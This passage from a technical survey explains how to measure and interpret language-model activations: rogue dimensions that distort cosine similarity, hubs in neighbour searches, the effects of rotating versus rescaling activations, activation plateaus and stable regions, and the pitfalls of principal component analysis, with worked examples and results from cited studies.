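A constant coordinate would raise all the cosines but might not change which pairs are most similar. To see whether rogue dimensions also affected the ranking, Timkey and van Schijndel removed the top coordinates and correlated the new cosines with the original ones. The last two columns give the share of the variation in the original cosines that the remaining coordinates explain.

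| Model and layer | Average cosine | Share from the top coordinate | Explained without the top one | Explained without the top three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, layer 12 | 0.89 | 76% | 82% | 23% |
| BERT, layer 11 | 0.51 | 88% | 5% | 5% |
| RoBERTa, layer 12 | 0.75 | 66% | 57% | 30% |
| XLNet, layer 11 | 0.98 | 99.6% | 12% | 15% |

In layer 11 of BERT, one of the 768 coordinates mostly determines how pairs rank by cosine. The average cosine of random pairs can hide this problem. Suppose one coordinate has mean 0 and a standard deviation of 100, while the other 767 have a standard deviation of 1. Most cosines will be close to 1 or −1, depending on whether the two vectors' values on that coordinate have the same sign, but their average will be 0.

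The coordinates that dominate cosine similarity, called rogue dimensions, don't dominate the network's behaviour to the same degree. When Timkey and van Schijndel set them to zero in the final layers of GPT-2 and XLNet, the predicted probabilities barely changed. The mismatch was smaller in BERT. Rogue dimensions may still be useful. *Not a nuisance but a useful heuristic* (2025) treats them as a way for language models to favour frequent tokens. Adler and colleagues point out that they also affect every other coordinate through normalisation, because they dominate the scale by which the model divides each activation.

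Newer models also have unusually large coordinates. Adler and colleagues counted coordinates whose typical size was more than 15 times the median in at least one layer. They found 10 in GPT-2, 25 of 2,304 in Gemma 2 2B and 53 of 5,120 in Qwen-3-14B.

### Four repairs

Each of the common repairs removes some information along with the problem.

| Repair | Procedure | What it discards |
|---|---|---|
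| Centring | Subtract the average activation | Whatever all the activations share |
| Standardising | Centre, then divide each coordinate by its standard deviation | Differences in how much the coordinates vary |
| Removing top components | Centre, then remove the projection onto the few directions of greatest variance | Any information those directions carry |
| Rank correlation | Replace each value by its rank within its own vector, then correlate the ranks | The sizes of the values |

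Centring only shifts the cloud, so a coordinate that varies too much still varies just as much. Standardising fixes this by giving every coordinate the same variance, but it can also magnify noise, because a coordinate that hardly varied before now gets as much weight as any other. Standardising and rank correlation both depend on the choice of axes, as L1 distance does.

Rank correlation limits how much one huge value can contribute. The vectors (100, 3, 1, 2) and (100, 1, 3, 2) have a cosine of 0.9996, but their ranks, (4, 3, 1, 2) and (4, 1, 3, 2), have a correlation of only 0.2. With 768 coordinates, agreement on the largest coordinate adds about 0.004 to the rank correlation.

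Timkey and van Schijndel tested the repairs against people's similarity ratings for 4,577 word pairs. They represented each word by its average activation over 200 to 500 sentences. Standardising gave the most consistent improvement. Rank correlation helped in every layer, though often by less. Centring alone helped in most models but not in the final layers of GPT-2 and XLNet, where the rogue dimensions have very high variance as well as a large mean. Removing the top seven components left the final layers of GPT-2 and RoBERTa with a poor match to the ratings.

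Earlier studies had found that raw cosines in the last layers hardly matched human ratings, which suggested that these layers lose information about word meaning. After the repairs, the later layers matched the ratings about as well as the middle ones, so the apparent loss came from using raw cosines to measure similarity.

However, a better score after a repair isn't always evidence about the model. In *Extracting Sentence Embeddings from Pretrained Transformer Models*, Stankevičius and Lukoševičius (2025) tested several of these repairs on sentence similarity, including on sentence vectors built from random token vectors. The repairs improved the random vectors so much that they performed almost as well as BERT's activations. Two sentences that share words also share part of their average vector, even if each token's vector is random. Sentence comparisons therefore need a random-vector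 baseline before a good score is attributed to the model.

### When another metric beats cosine

An analyst can also change the metric instead of correcting the activations. Parupudi compared 19 metrics on 19 encoders, models that turn a text into one vector, with between 22 million and 7 billion parameters. Seven datasets contained sentence pairs labelled for similarity, paraphrase or logical entailment, and each metric's score was its rank correlation with those labels.

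The results depended on how much of the total variance lay in the most variable coordinate. In ten encoders this share was below 1%, and the best alternative to cosine improved the score by 0.001 on average. In the other nine the share was above 1%, and the best alternative improved the score by 0.055, about 17% of cosine's average of 0.324 on those encoders.

| Metric | Gain over cosine, nine encoders with a dominant coordinate | Gain over cosine, other ten |
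|---|---|---|
| Rank correlation | +0.053 | 0.000 |
| Canberra distance | +0.051 | −0.004 |
| Manhattan distance (L1) | +0.028 | −0.001 |
| Euclidean distance | −0.006 | 0.000 |
| Dot product | −0.152 | −0.019 |

Canberra distance divides each coordinate difference by the sum of the two absolute values before adding, so large coordinates don't dominate the total. Manhattan distance doesn't square the differences, which also limits the effect of one large value.

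The gain from switching metric correlated at 0.95 with the top coordinate's share of the variance, or 0.91 without GPT-2, where that coordinate holds 41% of the variance. The gain correlated at only 0.69 with the average cosine of random pairs, because a large offset on its own doesn't make cosine rankings unreliable. In the encoder E5-large, for example, random pairs have an average cosine of 0.70, but the top coordinate holds just 0.2% of the variance, and no alternative metric helps.

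Parupudi also removed the ten directions of greatest variance from each encoder. In the nine affected encoders, cosine's average score rose from 0.324 to 0.417, and the advantage of the other metrics shrank by 87%. Removing ten random directions shrank it by only 10%. The best alternative metric averaged about 0.38 on the original vectors, so in these tests removing the top directions raised scores more than changing the metric did. But it lowered cosine's score by 0.014 in the other ten encoders, where those directions carried useful information. It therefore makes sense to measure the top coordinate's share before removing them.

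### Hubs

Even with a suitable metric, hubs can distort a neighbour search. The k-occurrence of a point x, written N_k(x), is the number of points that have x among their k nearest neighbours. If all the points come from one set, the average k-occurrence is exactly k, because each point hands out k places. A hub's count is far above that average. The standard summary is the skewness of the counts:

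skewness = average of ((N_k − mean) / standard deviation)³.

The skewness of the neighbour counts is 0 for a symmetric distribution and large when a few points have very high counts. For example, take the four corners of a square and its centre, with k = 1. Every corner's nearest neighbour is the centre, and the centre's is one of the corners, chosen arbitrarily because they are tied. The centre therefore has a count of 4, the chosen corner has 1 and the other three corners have 0, which gives a skewness of 1.3.

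In high dimensions, points slightly closer than usual to the mean of the data tend to become hubs. In a Gaussian cloud with d dimensions, a point at distance r from the centre has an average squared distance of r² + d from the other points, because the dot products average to zero. A smaller r therefore brings the point closer to all the others at once.

Among 10,000 such points in 300 dimensions, r² is typically 300, with a standard deviation of 24.5. Each point has a list of its ten nearest neighbours. A point two standard deviations below the typical r² has r² = 251. To appear in another point's list, it needs a squared distance below roughly 477, compared with a typical 600. It is that close to about 0.9% of the other points, compared with 0.1% for the average point. It therefore appears in about 90 lists instead of 10, although it is still far from almost every other point. In three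 dimensions, a point near the centre has little advantage, because most points have much closer neighbours in their own part of the cloud.

### Useful hubs and nuisance hubs

Nielsen and colleagues looked for hubs in five language models with 6.7 to 8 billion parameters: OPT, Llama 3, Pythia, OLMo and Mistral. They used three datasets, each with 50,000 contexts of 20 words, and counted a point as a hub if it was among the ten nearest neighbours of at least 100 points.

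They first studied prediction, treating the ten most probable next tokens as a context's nearest neighbours. Every model had hundreds of hubs and a skewness above 40. In Pythia, on Pile10k, a varied collection of texts, one token was among the top ten for 11,715 contexts. The leading hubs were tokens such as "the", "and" and the comma, which are often good guesses. When Pythia's first choice was a hub, it was right 39% of the time, compared with 28% for other tokens. Hub predictions were more accurate in all 15 combinations of model and dataset.

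The hubs also changed with the type of text. In Pythia's predictions on Pile10k, a hub's k-occurrence had a rank correlation of 0.71 with its token's frequency in Pile10k, but only 0.25 with that token's frequency in a collection of books. These hubs therefore reflect the text the model is predicting, and removing them would discard something the model has learned.

The hubs that appeared when Nielsen and colleagues compared activations with one another were much less useful. With Euclidean distance between final-layer activations at the last token, Pythia had 404 hubs on Pile10k, and one context was in 887 nearest-neighbour lists. Rescaling the activations to length 1 reduced these figures to 156 and 455. OLMo had only 41 hubs, so the size of the problem varies between models. One of Pythia's hubs, a fragment of a citation about packing objects into bins, was among the ten nearest neighbours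 of a passage about someone photographed in Bahia and another about people evicted from their land. Nielsen and colleagues judged relevance by reading examples like these, so they don't give a rate of bad matches.

Comparing the output vectors of vocabulary tokens also produced hubs, mostly junk tokens such as long runs of spaces. In Llama, one token appeared in 75,630 nearest-neighbour lists. Concentration of distances can't be the whole explanation, because the distances between output vectors in Llama, OLMo and Mistral ranged down to zero. The cause in these models is still unknown.

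### Why prediction escapes concentration

Nielsen and colleagues explain the contrast with a theorem. They define the distance between a context and a token as 1 − p, where p is the probability the model gives that token. Durrant and Kabán proved the converse of Beyer and colleagues' theorem: distances can concentrate only if their variance, divided by their squared mean, tends to 0. For a vocabulary of v tokens, the proof has three steps:

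1. The probabilities sum to 1, so their average is 1/v. The mean distance is therefore 1 − 1/v, whatever the dimension.
2. The variance of the distance is the average of (p − 1/v)² over tokens and contexts.
3. This average tends to 0 only if the predictions approach equal probabilities for all tokens in every context, and a language model learns to do the opposite.

The theorem's guarantee is limited because it keeps the vocabulary fixed while the dimension grows, and for a large vocabulary the ratio is tiny anyway. If a model puts half the probability on one of 50,000 tokens and spreads the rest thinly, almost all the tokens are at nearly the same distance, close to 1, and the ratio is about 0.000005. A Gaussian cloud in 300 dimensions has a ratio of 0.007 for squared distances, more than a thousand times as large. Prediction still works because the likely token is much nearer than the others,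 at a distance of 0.5, so a little noise won't change which token is nearest.

This advantage doesn't extend to other comparisons. Nielsen and colleagues also applied softmax to the dot products between pairs of contexts. Usually, nearly all of a context's probability went to the context itself, which left the others almost tied near zero. In OPT, nine contexts appeared in almost all 50,000 nearest-neighbour lists.

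### A procedure for neighbour searches

The following checks take little computation once the activations are stored.

1. Centre the activations. Use the same layer and the same kind of token position throughout, and compute the average from a large, varied reference set. Then find the share of variance in the most variable coordinate. If it is above about 1%, as in Parupudi's nine affected encoders, standardise the coordinates or remove the top components, and note which matches change.

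2. Compare the scores with those of random pairs. If centring isn't possible, rescale a cosine s to (s − μ) / (1 − μ), where μ is the average for unrelated pairs in the same model and layer. *Code-Switching Reveals Language Anchoring in Multilingual LLMs* uses a correction of this kind. With μ = 0.90, a cosine of 0.93 becomes 0.3. The top match is also the best of many candidates, so a fairer comparison is with the top scores that unrelated queries get from the same store. If those are usually around 0.40, a top score of 0.41 means very little.

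3. Repeat the search with a second metric that can disagree with the first. Rank correlation is a good choice after cosine. Euclidean distance on vectors of length 1 isn't, because it always gives the same order. *From Associations to Activations* (2026) measures agreement as the number of neighbours that two lists share, divided by k. Two random lists of ten from 10,000 candidates would have an average overlap of 0.001, so even an overlap of 0.3 is far above chance, although it means that seven of the ten neighbours depend on the metric.

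4. Count the hubs. Compute N_k for every stored activation, then report the skewness and the largest count. *Rethinking Metrics for Lexical Semantic Change Detection* (2026) adds two simple figures: the share of points whose nearest neighbour is the biggest hub, and the share that are never anyone's nearest neighbour. The second should be read against a baseline, since *GICDM* (2026) shows that the share of points in nobody's list rises with dimension even for Gaussian data. If a match also appears in hundreds of unrelated lists, inspect it before using it to interpret the query. It may be a nuisance hub, or it may be a frequent pattern that really does fit many inputs.

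## How the network responds when an activation is moved

Cosines, distances and neighbour lists compare activations without running the rest of the network. A more direct test is to move an activation by a known amount, run the remaining layers, and measure how much the output changes. Moves of equal length often have noticeably different effects, so distance alone is not enough to predict how much the output will change. The effect also depends on whether the move changes the activation's length or its direction, and on which direction it takes.

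### Length disappears, then returns

*Chaos in reason* (2026) gives the derivative of RMSNorm, which shows how much of a small change δ in a stream vector x reaches the next layer. The normalised vector changes by

(√d / ‖x‖) × (the part of δ perpendicular to x).

The part of δ along x changes only x's length, so it has no effect. The effect of the perpendicular part is inversely proportional to that length. LayerNorm also removes any change along (1, 1, …, 1).

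The stream vector's length still affects how far the layer's output turns it. Suppose the stream vector has length 20 and the layer adds a perpendicular vector of length 5. If we first rescale the stream vector to length 15 or 25, the layer receives the same normalised input and adds the same vector, but this turns the stream vector more at length 15 and less at length 25 than it did at length 20.

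| Length before the layer | Turn caused by the layer | Length after the layer |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | 18.4° | 15.8 |
| 20 | 14.0° | 20.6 |
| 25 | 11.3° | 25.5 |

The next layer therefore gets a different input in each case. A change in length that the first layer couldn't detect has become a change in direction, which later layers can detect.

Stream vectors usually grow as they pass through a model, so later layers need larger outputs to turn them by the same angle. In *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025) found that the layers' contributions in Llama 3.1 70B, relative to the length of the stream vector, were fairly steady in the first half of the model, dropped sharply near the middle and rose again only in the last few layers. Later layers could learn larger weights to compensate, but most training includes weight decay, which penalizes large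 weights.

Activation length also varies between tokens at the same layer. Figliolia and Millidge (2026), in *Scaling Adaptive Depth with Norm-Agnostic Residual Networks*, point out that a layer can't adjust its output to this length, because normalisation removes it from the layer's input. The layer can only suit its output to the average length, so it rotates unusually short vectors too far and unusually long ones too little. Their alternative design stores the length separately and makes the amount of rotation independent of it. This design outperformed standard transformers, with larger gains in deeper models.

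### Rotation and rescaling over the same distance

Comparing the effects of direction and length fairly requires moves of the same size. Vardhan and Teja (2026), in *Disentangling Direction and Magnitude in Transformer Representations*, matched them by Euclidean distance. To move an activation h by a distance δ without turning it, they multiplied it by 1 + δ/‖h‖ or 1 − δ/‖h‖, chosen at random. To move it the same distance without changing its length, they rotated it towards a random perpendicular direction. A rotation by an angle θ satisfies

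‖h − h′‖² = 2‖h‖²(1 − cos θ),

so a displacement of δ requires

θ = arccos(1 − δ² / (2‖h‖²)).

They applied these moves to Pythia-410M, a model with 24 layers and a width of 1,024, at every token position in each of layers 8 to 15. Activations in these layers typically have lengths between 15 and 25, and the angles in the table are for a length of 20. They measured the loss, which is the average negative log-probability of the correct next token, on 281 Wikipedia sentences. It was 4.107 before any intervention.

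| Displacement (δ) | Angle of rotation | Loss increase, rescaling | Loss increase, rotation | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.9° | 0.009 | 0.368 | 42.9 |
| 2 | 5.7° | 0.042 | 0.983 | 23.2 |
| 5 | 14.4° | 0.700 | 3.757 | 5.4 |
| 10 | 29.0° | 3.262 | 7.061 | 2.2 |
| 15 | 44.0° | 4.600 | 7.718 | 1.7 |
| 20 | 60.0° | 5.433 | 7.750 | 1.4 |

Rotation was far more harmful than rescaling at small displacements, but the ratio of the damage fell quickly as displacement grew. One reason is that the damage from rotation levels off. At a displacement of 10, the loss is already about 11.2, which is worse than the 10.8 from guessing uniformly among 50,000 tokens. At 20, the comparison is also no longer with pure rescaling, because shortening a vector of length 15 by 20 reverses its direction.

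Rotation displaces later activations more than rescaling does, even though the researchers apply moves of equal length. With δ = 5, rotation had displaced the activations by 35.9 at layer 15 and 123.8 at the final layer, compared with 12.7 and 38.9 for rescaling. Some of this growth comes from repeating the intervention. Eight independent moves of length 5 would add up to about 14 without amplification, so up to layer 15 the network amplified the rotations but not the rescalings.

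### Agreement between subject and verb

The result reversed on a grammar test, where rescaling lowered accuracy more than rotation did. Vardhan and Teja used 200 pairs of sentences such as "The dogs run" and "The dogs runs", and checked whether the model gave the grammatical one a higher probability. Its accuracy was 89.5% before any intervention, and guessing would score 50%. With δ = 5, rescaling reduced accuracy to 69.1% and rotation to 87.9%. With δ = 10, rescaling reduced it to 56.0% and rotation to 77.1%.

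These results are compatible with the loss figures because the grammar test compares the probabilities of two almost identical sentences. Damage that lowers both probabilities by the same factor doesn't affect the score, so rotation can make the model's predictions much worse without changing the outcome of most comparisons.

It is less clear why rescaling harms agreement. Vardhan and Teja suggest that an activation's length encodes the token's depth in the sentence's grammatical tree. The correlation between length and depth was only 0.142, so depth accounts for about 2% of the variation in length. Rescaling reduced the correlation to 0.036, while rotation reduced it only to 0.126. This difference is weak support for the explanation. Rescaling scrambles lengths and rotation preserves them by design, so the correlation would fall more under rescaling whether or not the model uses length to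 track grammar.

They also tried to trace the damage by restoring parts of the undisturbed computation. Restoring the original attention outputs removed 28.4% of the extra loss from rotation and 15.2% of that from rescaling. Restoring the LayerNorm outputs in layers 8 to 15 removed 13.7% of the extra loss from rotation and 29.9% of that from rescaling. This second restoration gives those layers their normal inputs, so they add their normal outputs to the residual stream. The remaining damage must therefore come from the altered stream that reaches later layers.

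### Does the result hold in other models?

The gap in loss was larger in Pythia-1.4B, where rotation did 56.8 times as much damage as rescaling at a displacement of 2. The ratio was 32.7 in OPT-1.3B, which also uses LayerNorm, but in this model restoring attention helped more after rescaling than after rotation. In TinyLlama-1.1B, which uses RMSNorm, rescaling did about five times as much damage as rotation (a ratio of 0.2).

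One model isn't enough to show that RMSNorm is the cause. A displacement of 2 can also be a much larger share of an activation's length in one model than in another. Guda tested ten newer models from families that use RMSNorm and found that direction mattered more than length. Scrambling the direction of most of the residual stream, while preserving its length, changed the next-token predictions by a Kullback–Leibler divergence of 2.846 on average. Halving the length of the same part changed them by only 0.047. However, the two moves differed in size. Halving a vector moves it by half its length, while scrambling its direction moves it by about √2 times its length, nearly three times as far.

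The Pythia experiments used only five random seeds, one type of grammatical agreement and random directions of rotation. A random direction in 1,024 dimensions is nearly perpendicular to almost any given feature vector, so these rotations are weak evidence about what happens when an activation moves along a feature.

### Activation plateaus

An activation early in a model can sometimes move a long way with little effect on the predictions. In *Activation plateaus & sensitive directions in GPT2*, Heimersheim and Mendel (2024) rotated the last token's activation near the start of GPT-2 small towards random points. The predictions barely changed until the angle reached about 40 degrees. When they started from a random point with the same mean and covariance as real activations, the predictions changed immediately. They called the flat region around a real activation an activation plateau.

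Vardhan and Teja rotated every token at eight successive layers, which may be why rotations of about 3 degrees noticeably raised the loss in Pythia. Heimersheim and Mendel moved one token at one early layer, so later layers could correct the change. Guda observed such a correction in a few directions that distinguish prompts from one another. After Guda rotated an activation's component in these directions by more than 100 degrees at an early layer, it was less than 2 degrees from its original direction by the second-to-last layer. This held in all seven models that weren't mixtures of experts or from the GPT-OSS family.

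Plateaus become sharper from layer to layer. In *Activation plateaus*, Shinkle and Heimersheim (2025) gradually moved activations in GPT-2 Large from one prompt's value to another's. Holding the feedforward layers' outputs fixed along the path removed the plateaus, while fixing the attention outputs had little effect. A version of the model without LayerNorm had almost the same plateaus, so they don't require normalisation, although that version was fine-tuned from a model with LayerNorm.

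A simple calculation shows how many slight distortions can build a sharp boundary. Let s be the position along a path, from 0 at the first activation to 1 at the second, and suppose every layer replaces s with

3s² − 2s³.

This function moves points slightly towards the nearer end. One layer moves s = 0.45 only to 0.425, but six layers move it to 0.08, and move 0.55 to 0.92. After six layers, the middle tenth of the path therefore accounts for 84% of the change, while moving from 0 to 0.3 has almost no effect.

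### Stable regions

Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024), in *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, studied the areas between these boundaries. They took the last token's activations, A and B, from two prompts after the first layer. They then replaced A with

A + α(B − A)

for 50 values of α between 0 and 1, and measured how far the final layer's activation moved from its original value.

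Janiak and colleagues gradually moved an activation in Qwen2-0.5B from its value for one prompt to its value for another. Between "The house at the end of the street was very" and the same text with "in" instead of "very", the output hardly changed at first, then jumped, then hardly changed again. Between "She opened the dusty book and a cloud of mist" and the version ending in "dust", the output changed almost linearly. They concluded that the activations for the first pair of prompts lie in different stable regions and those for the second pair probably lie in the same one.

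They repeated the experiment with 1,000 pairs of unrelated ten-token passages in OLMo and Qwen2 models with up to 7 billion parameters. The jumps became sharper with model size and with training, while untrained models gave nearly straight lines. The comparison with untrained models matters because a straight path between two activations passes through shorter vectors, which turn faster for the same step. For two perpendicular activations of equal length, this effect alone makes the normalised output change about 1.3 times as fast in the middle of the path as on average. That is too little to explain the sharpest jumps, where the output changed more than ten times as fast as on average.

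These regions are also much larger than polytopes, which earlier researchers had used to describe how networks divide up their activation space. On a path that appeared to cross one boundary between the larger regions, hundreds or thousands of gate values in the last feedforward layer changed sign, and each sign change crosses a border between polytopes.

Many regions after the first layer may reflect the current token more than the meaning of the text. Of the 1,000 pairs, those with the straightest curves consistently ended in the same token, while those with the sharpest jumps ended in different tokens. For instance, "And when the" and "a year since, how much I am in the" gave a nearly straight curve, although they have little in common besides the final "the".

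### Some directions cross the boundary sooner

The distance to a plateau's edge depends on the direction in which the activation is moved. In *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2*, Giglemiani, Petrova and colleagues (2024) moved real GPT-2 small activations, whose typical length is about 56. The output changed most sharply at an average distance of 20.6 when they moved towards other real activations, and 26.2 when they moved towards random points with the same mean and covariance. Artificial activations built from sparse autoencoder dictionary vectors had less pronounced plateaus than real activations, even when the angles between their components were realistic.

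Heimersheim and Mendel had found the same greater sensitivity to moves towards real activations, but later noted that baseline effects might explain much of it. *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs* (Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim, 2026) uses a stronger test, comparing feature directions with mixtures of the same directions, to check a prediction about superposition. If a network computes with more features than it has dimensions, it must suppress interference while still responding to real features. It should therefore be more sensitive to a move along one feature than to a move of the same size spread over several.

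One experiment rotated last-token activations after an early layer of Gemma-2-9B, keeping their length fixed, and measured the resulting change at the second-to-last layer. The plateau-breaking angle is the smallest rotation at which this change exceeds a threshold. For each pair of directions, the threshold is half the smaller of the two directions' maximum responses, using the median over 30 short prompts.

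Let α₁ and α₂ be the plateau-breaking angles for two perpendicular directions, and let α be the angle for a mixture with weights cos φ and sin φ. They fitted the results with the equation

(sin α cos φ / sin α₁)^p + (sin α sin φ / sin α₂)^p = 1.

Mixing the directions lengthens the plateau if p is greater than 2, but not if p = 2. For an even mixture of two equally sensitive directions, the value of sin α needed to leave the plateau is 2^(1/2 − 1/p) times the value for either direction alone. The last column of the table applies this formula to the average value of p.

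| Kind of direction | How the researchers chose it | Average p (95% interval) | Extra push for an even mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contrastive | Average difference between matched prompts, such as "He ran home" and "She ran home" | 2.42 (2.29–2.62) | 6.2% |
| Sparse autoencoder | Dictionary vectors of the most active units | 2.28 (2.14–2.47) | 4.3% |
| MELBO | Directions optimised to have a large effect on later layers | 2.21 (2.01–2.42) | 3.3% |
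| Principal components | Directions of greatest variance | 2.03 (1.94–2.12) | 0.5% |
| Random difference | Average difference between randomly paired prompts | 2.05 (2.00–2.10) | 0.8% |
| Random | Uniformly random directions | 2.03 (2.00–2.07) | 0.5% |

The random-difference directions are the strictest control, because they come from real activations in the same way as the contrastive ones but have no shared concept. Their p is close to 2, which suggests that the effect depends on the concepts. When the researchers gradually rotated the contrastive directions towards random ones, p fell from about 2.4 to 2.0. Contrastive directions gave average p values between 2.24 and 2.63 across six models and various layers, thresholds and measures of change.

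A value of p above 2 also means that no single inner product gives the distance to the plateau's edge in every direction. If p were exactly 2, the response to a move v would depend only on vᵀMv for some fixed matrix M. Such a matrix has at most d independent directions, so it can't single out many more than d features.

The preference for single features is small. Even for contrastive directions, an equal mixture needs only about 6% more push. The true effect may be larger if the tested directions only approximate the model's features. In a small artificial network with known features, p was between 3 and 3.4, but it fell to 2.3–2.6 when the test directions had a cosine of about 0.8 with the true ones. That network is much simpler than a language model. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim also report that, in preliminary searches, directions with a high p did not always behave like features.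 They add that plateaus might come from another kind of learned robustness rather than from error correction.

### Nearness and proportional effects

These experiments support only a limited version of the idea that nearby activations mean similar things. Two activations some distance apart in the same stable region can lead to similar predictions, while two closer activations on opposite sides of a boundary between regions may not. Even activations that lead to similar predictions don't necessarily mean similar things, because they may differ in information that affects only later tokens.

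Finlayson, Pernice and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins*, looked for such boundaries between pairs of activations in three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. They moved along a circle from one activation to the other and measured how fast the output of a block of layers changed. Pairs of real activations usually had a zone of rapid change between them. Pairs of artificial activations with the same mean and covariance generally did not, even though the output changed slowly around each artificial activation. A low rate of change near an activation is therefore not enough to show that it is real.

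Effects also don't grow in proportion to distance. Doubling the rotation in Pythia from δ = 1 to δ = 2 multiplied the extra loss by 2.7, while doubling it from 10 to 20 added only 10%. The matrix G behind the Fisher–Rao distance describes only small moves, so it can't capture this pattern. Experiments that move or steer activations therefore need to test several strengths, because a single push may be too weak to leave a plateau or so strong that it goes past the intended region.

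Finlayson and colleagues used this idea to choose the strength of a vector that steers Llama 3.1 from English to Chinese. For each token, they looked along the steering direction for a second zone of slow change and moved the activation to the point in that zone where change was slowest. On new Wikipedia text, 10.6% of the model's most likely next tokens were still non-Chinese, compared with 11.2% for the best fixed strength. On other web text, 6.6% were non-Chinese, compared with 8.2%. Choosing the best strength for each token after seeing the results would have reduced the share to 4.4% on the Wikipedia text and 3.9% on the other web text.

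## Principal component analysis of activations

Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the directions, called principal components, along which a set of activations varies most. Activations have hundreds or thousands of coordinates, and a PCA plot usually shows only the first two components. Jolliffe and Cadima (2016), in *Principal component analysis*, describe the components as new uncorrelated variables that successively maximise variance. However, a direction can have high variance for reasons that have little to do with the property being studied. For example, a few unusual tokens often produce most of the variance in a language model's activations.

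### The calculation

Put n activations of width d into a table X, with one row per activation. PCA then takes five steps:

1. Subtract the average activation from every row.
2. Form the covariance matrix C = XᵀX / n. Its diagonal holds the variance of each coordinate, and its other entries show how pairs of coordinates vary together.
3. Find the eigenvectors of C, the directions v that C only stretches, so that Cv = λv. These are the principal components. They are perpendicular to one another, and the eigenvalue λ is the variance along each one. Sort them from the largest eigenvalue to the smallest.
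4. Take the dot product of each centred activation with the first few components, each scaled to length 1. These numbers, called scores, are the coordinates in the plot.
5. Divide each eigenvalue by the sum of all the eigenvalues to get the share of variance that the component explains.

The variance along any unit vector v is vᵀCv. If v has components c₁, …, c_d along the eigenvectors, this equals λ₁c₁² + … + λ_d c_d². The squares sum to 1, so the variance is a weighted average of the eigenvalues. It is largest when all the weight is on λ₁, which happens when v points along the first eigenvector, so that direction is PC1. The same argument, restricted to directions perpendicular to PC1, gives PC2.

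For example, the four activations (9, 5), (1, 1), (4, 5) and (6, 1) have an average of (5, 3), and subtracting it leaves (4, 2), (−4, −2), (−1, 2) and (1, −2). The covariance matrix has the rows (8.5, 3) and (3, 4). Multiplying it by (2, 1) gives (20, 10), which is 10 times (2, 1), and multiplying it by (−1, 2) gives (−2.5, 5), which is 2.5 times (−1, 2). PC1 therefore points along (2, 1) and explains 10/12.5 = 80% of the variance, and PC2 explains the other 20%.

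The four scores on PC1 are 4.47, −4.47, 0 and 0. The last two activations project to the same point, although they are 4.47 apart in the original space. The sign of a component is arbitrary, since (−2, −1) would work equally well. Left and right in a PCA plot therefore have no meaning of their own.

### What PCA guarantees

For a given number of dimensions, PCA finds the line, plane or higher-dimensional flat surface that fits the data with the smallest squared error. By the Pythagorean theorem, the squared length of a centred activation equals the squared length of its projection plus its squared distance from that projection. The total is fixed, so keeping the most variance also leaves the smallest error. In the example, projecting onto PC1 gives squared errors of 0, 0, 5 and 5, which average 2.5, the eigenvalue of the component left out.

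Projection never increases the distance between two points. Groups that are far apart in a PCA plot are therefore at least that far apart in the full space, but points that look close in the plot may also be far apart there. The plot must use the raw scores and the same scale on both axes for its gaps to be reliable in this way. Some software rescales every component to equal variance, which can exaggerate a small gap along PC2.

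Researchers often summarize PCA results by the number of components needed to explain a set share of the variance. *Transformers learn factored representations* (2026) treats this number, at thresholds such as 98%, as the number of effective dimensions a model uses. The number can be very low even when the model needs many more directions.

### Low variance can hide what matters

Suppose activations have three independent coordinates. The first has a standard deviation of 10 and the second has a standard deviation of 5. The third is 1 for true statements and −1 for false ones, plus noise with a standard deviation of 0.2. The variances are 100, 25 and 1.04, so the first two coordinates are PC1 and PC2, and they explain 99.2% of the variance. A plot of these two components shows one elongated cloud, with true and false statements completely mixed. Yet a probe that uses the third coordinate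 misclassifies only about three statements in ten million.

In real models, too, the first principal component (PC1) can hold most of the variance but little of the information a task needs. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, trained probes on four text classification tasks, including sentiment and news topics. In GPT-2, where PC1 holds about 97% of the variance among token activations, the probes averaged 80.02% accuracy on the full activations and 80.04% with PC1 removed. Probes that used PC1 alone reached 38%, not much better than guessing. The results were similar in the seven other models.

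A feature's variance may also reflect how the network learned it. *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024) studied networks trained to compute several features of the same input. Each feature's share of the variance depended on its complexity, how common it was and when the network learned it. Lampinen (2025) warns in *Representation biases* that PCA can lead to biased conclusions about what a system computes because it emphasizes simple features.

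Low-variance directions also matter for prediction. *Variance Is Not Importance* (Salfati, 2026) projected GPT-2's activations in blocks 3 to 8 onto their leading principal components and measured how well the model still predicted text. The last column gives the model's uncertainty as the number of equally likely tokens it would be choosing among.

| Components kept | Variance kept | Equivalent number of equally likely tokens |
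|---|---|---|
| 768 (all) | 100% | 47 |
| 256 | about 99.9% | 145 |
| 64 | about 99% | 524 |
| 8 | about 95% | 3,441 |

Errors from one block carry over to the next, so projecting at a single block might do less damage. But the table shows that keeping 95% of the variance doesn't mean keeping 95% of what the model uses.

Salfati explains the result by defining a direction's importance as its variance multiplied by the model's sensitivity to it. This doesn't fit the other measurements in the paper. Adding the same amount of noise along each component changed the predictions about equally, so the model was roughly equally sensitive to all of them. Importance would then be about as concentrated as variance, and eight components should be nearly enough. More likely, a few extreme tokens produce most of the variance, so the leading components carry little information about how the other tokens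 differ.

### Components are not necessarily features

Principal components have to be perpendicular even when the features aren't. If the strengths of the earlier features "cat", (1, 0), and "happy", (0.6, 0.8), vary independently with variance 1, the covariance matrix has the rows (1.36, 0.48) and (0.48, 0.64). This is the matrix from the worked example divided by 6.25, so PC1 is again (2, 1), which is proportional to "cat" plus "happy". PC2 is proportional to their difference. Neither component is one of the features, although the two features generated all the data. Components can also have a wave shape that comes from the ordering of the inputs.

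The result also depends on the scale of the coordinates. Tripling the second coordinate in the worked example rotates PC1 from 27 to 73 degrees above the horizontal axis. Standardising the coordinates first may therefore produce quite different components.

The results of PCA also depend on which activations are used as inputs. *Reasoning under uncertainty in humans and language models* (2026) studied activations from a model playing a game over several rounds. Because a PCA of the individual games would have mixed several sources of variance, the paper first averaged the activations from games in which the model made the same choice in the same round. The first four components then explained 64% of the variance in one reasoning condition and 61% in the other. These shares would probably be lower for individual activations, because averaging removes the differences between individual games.

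### A component that passed further tests

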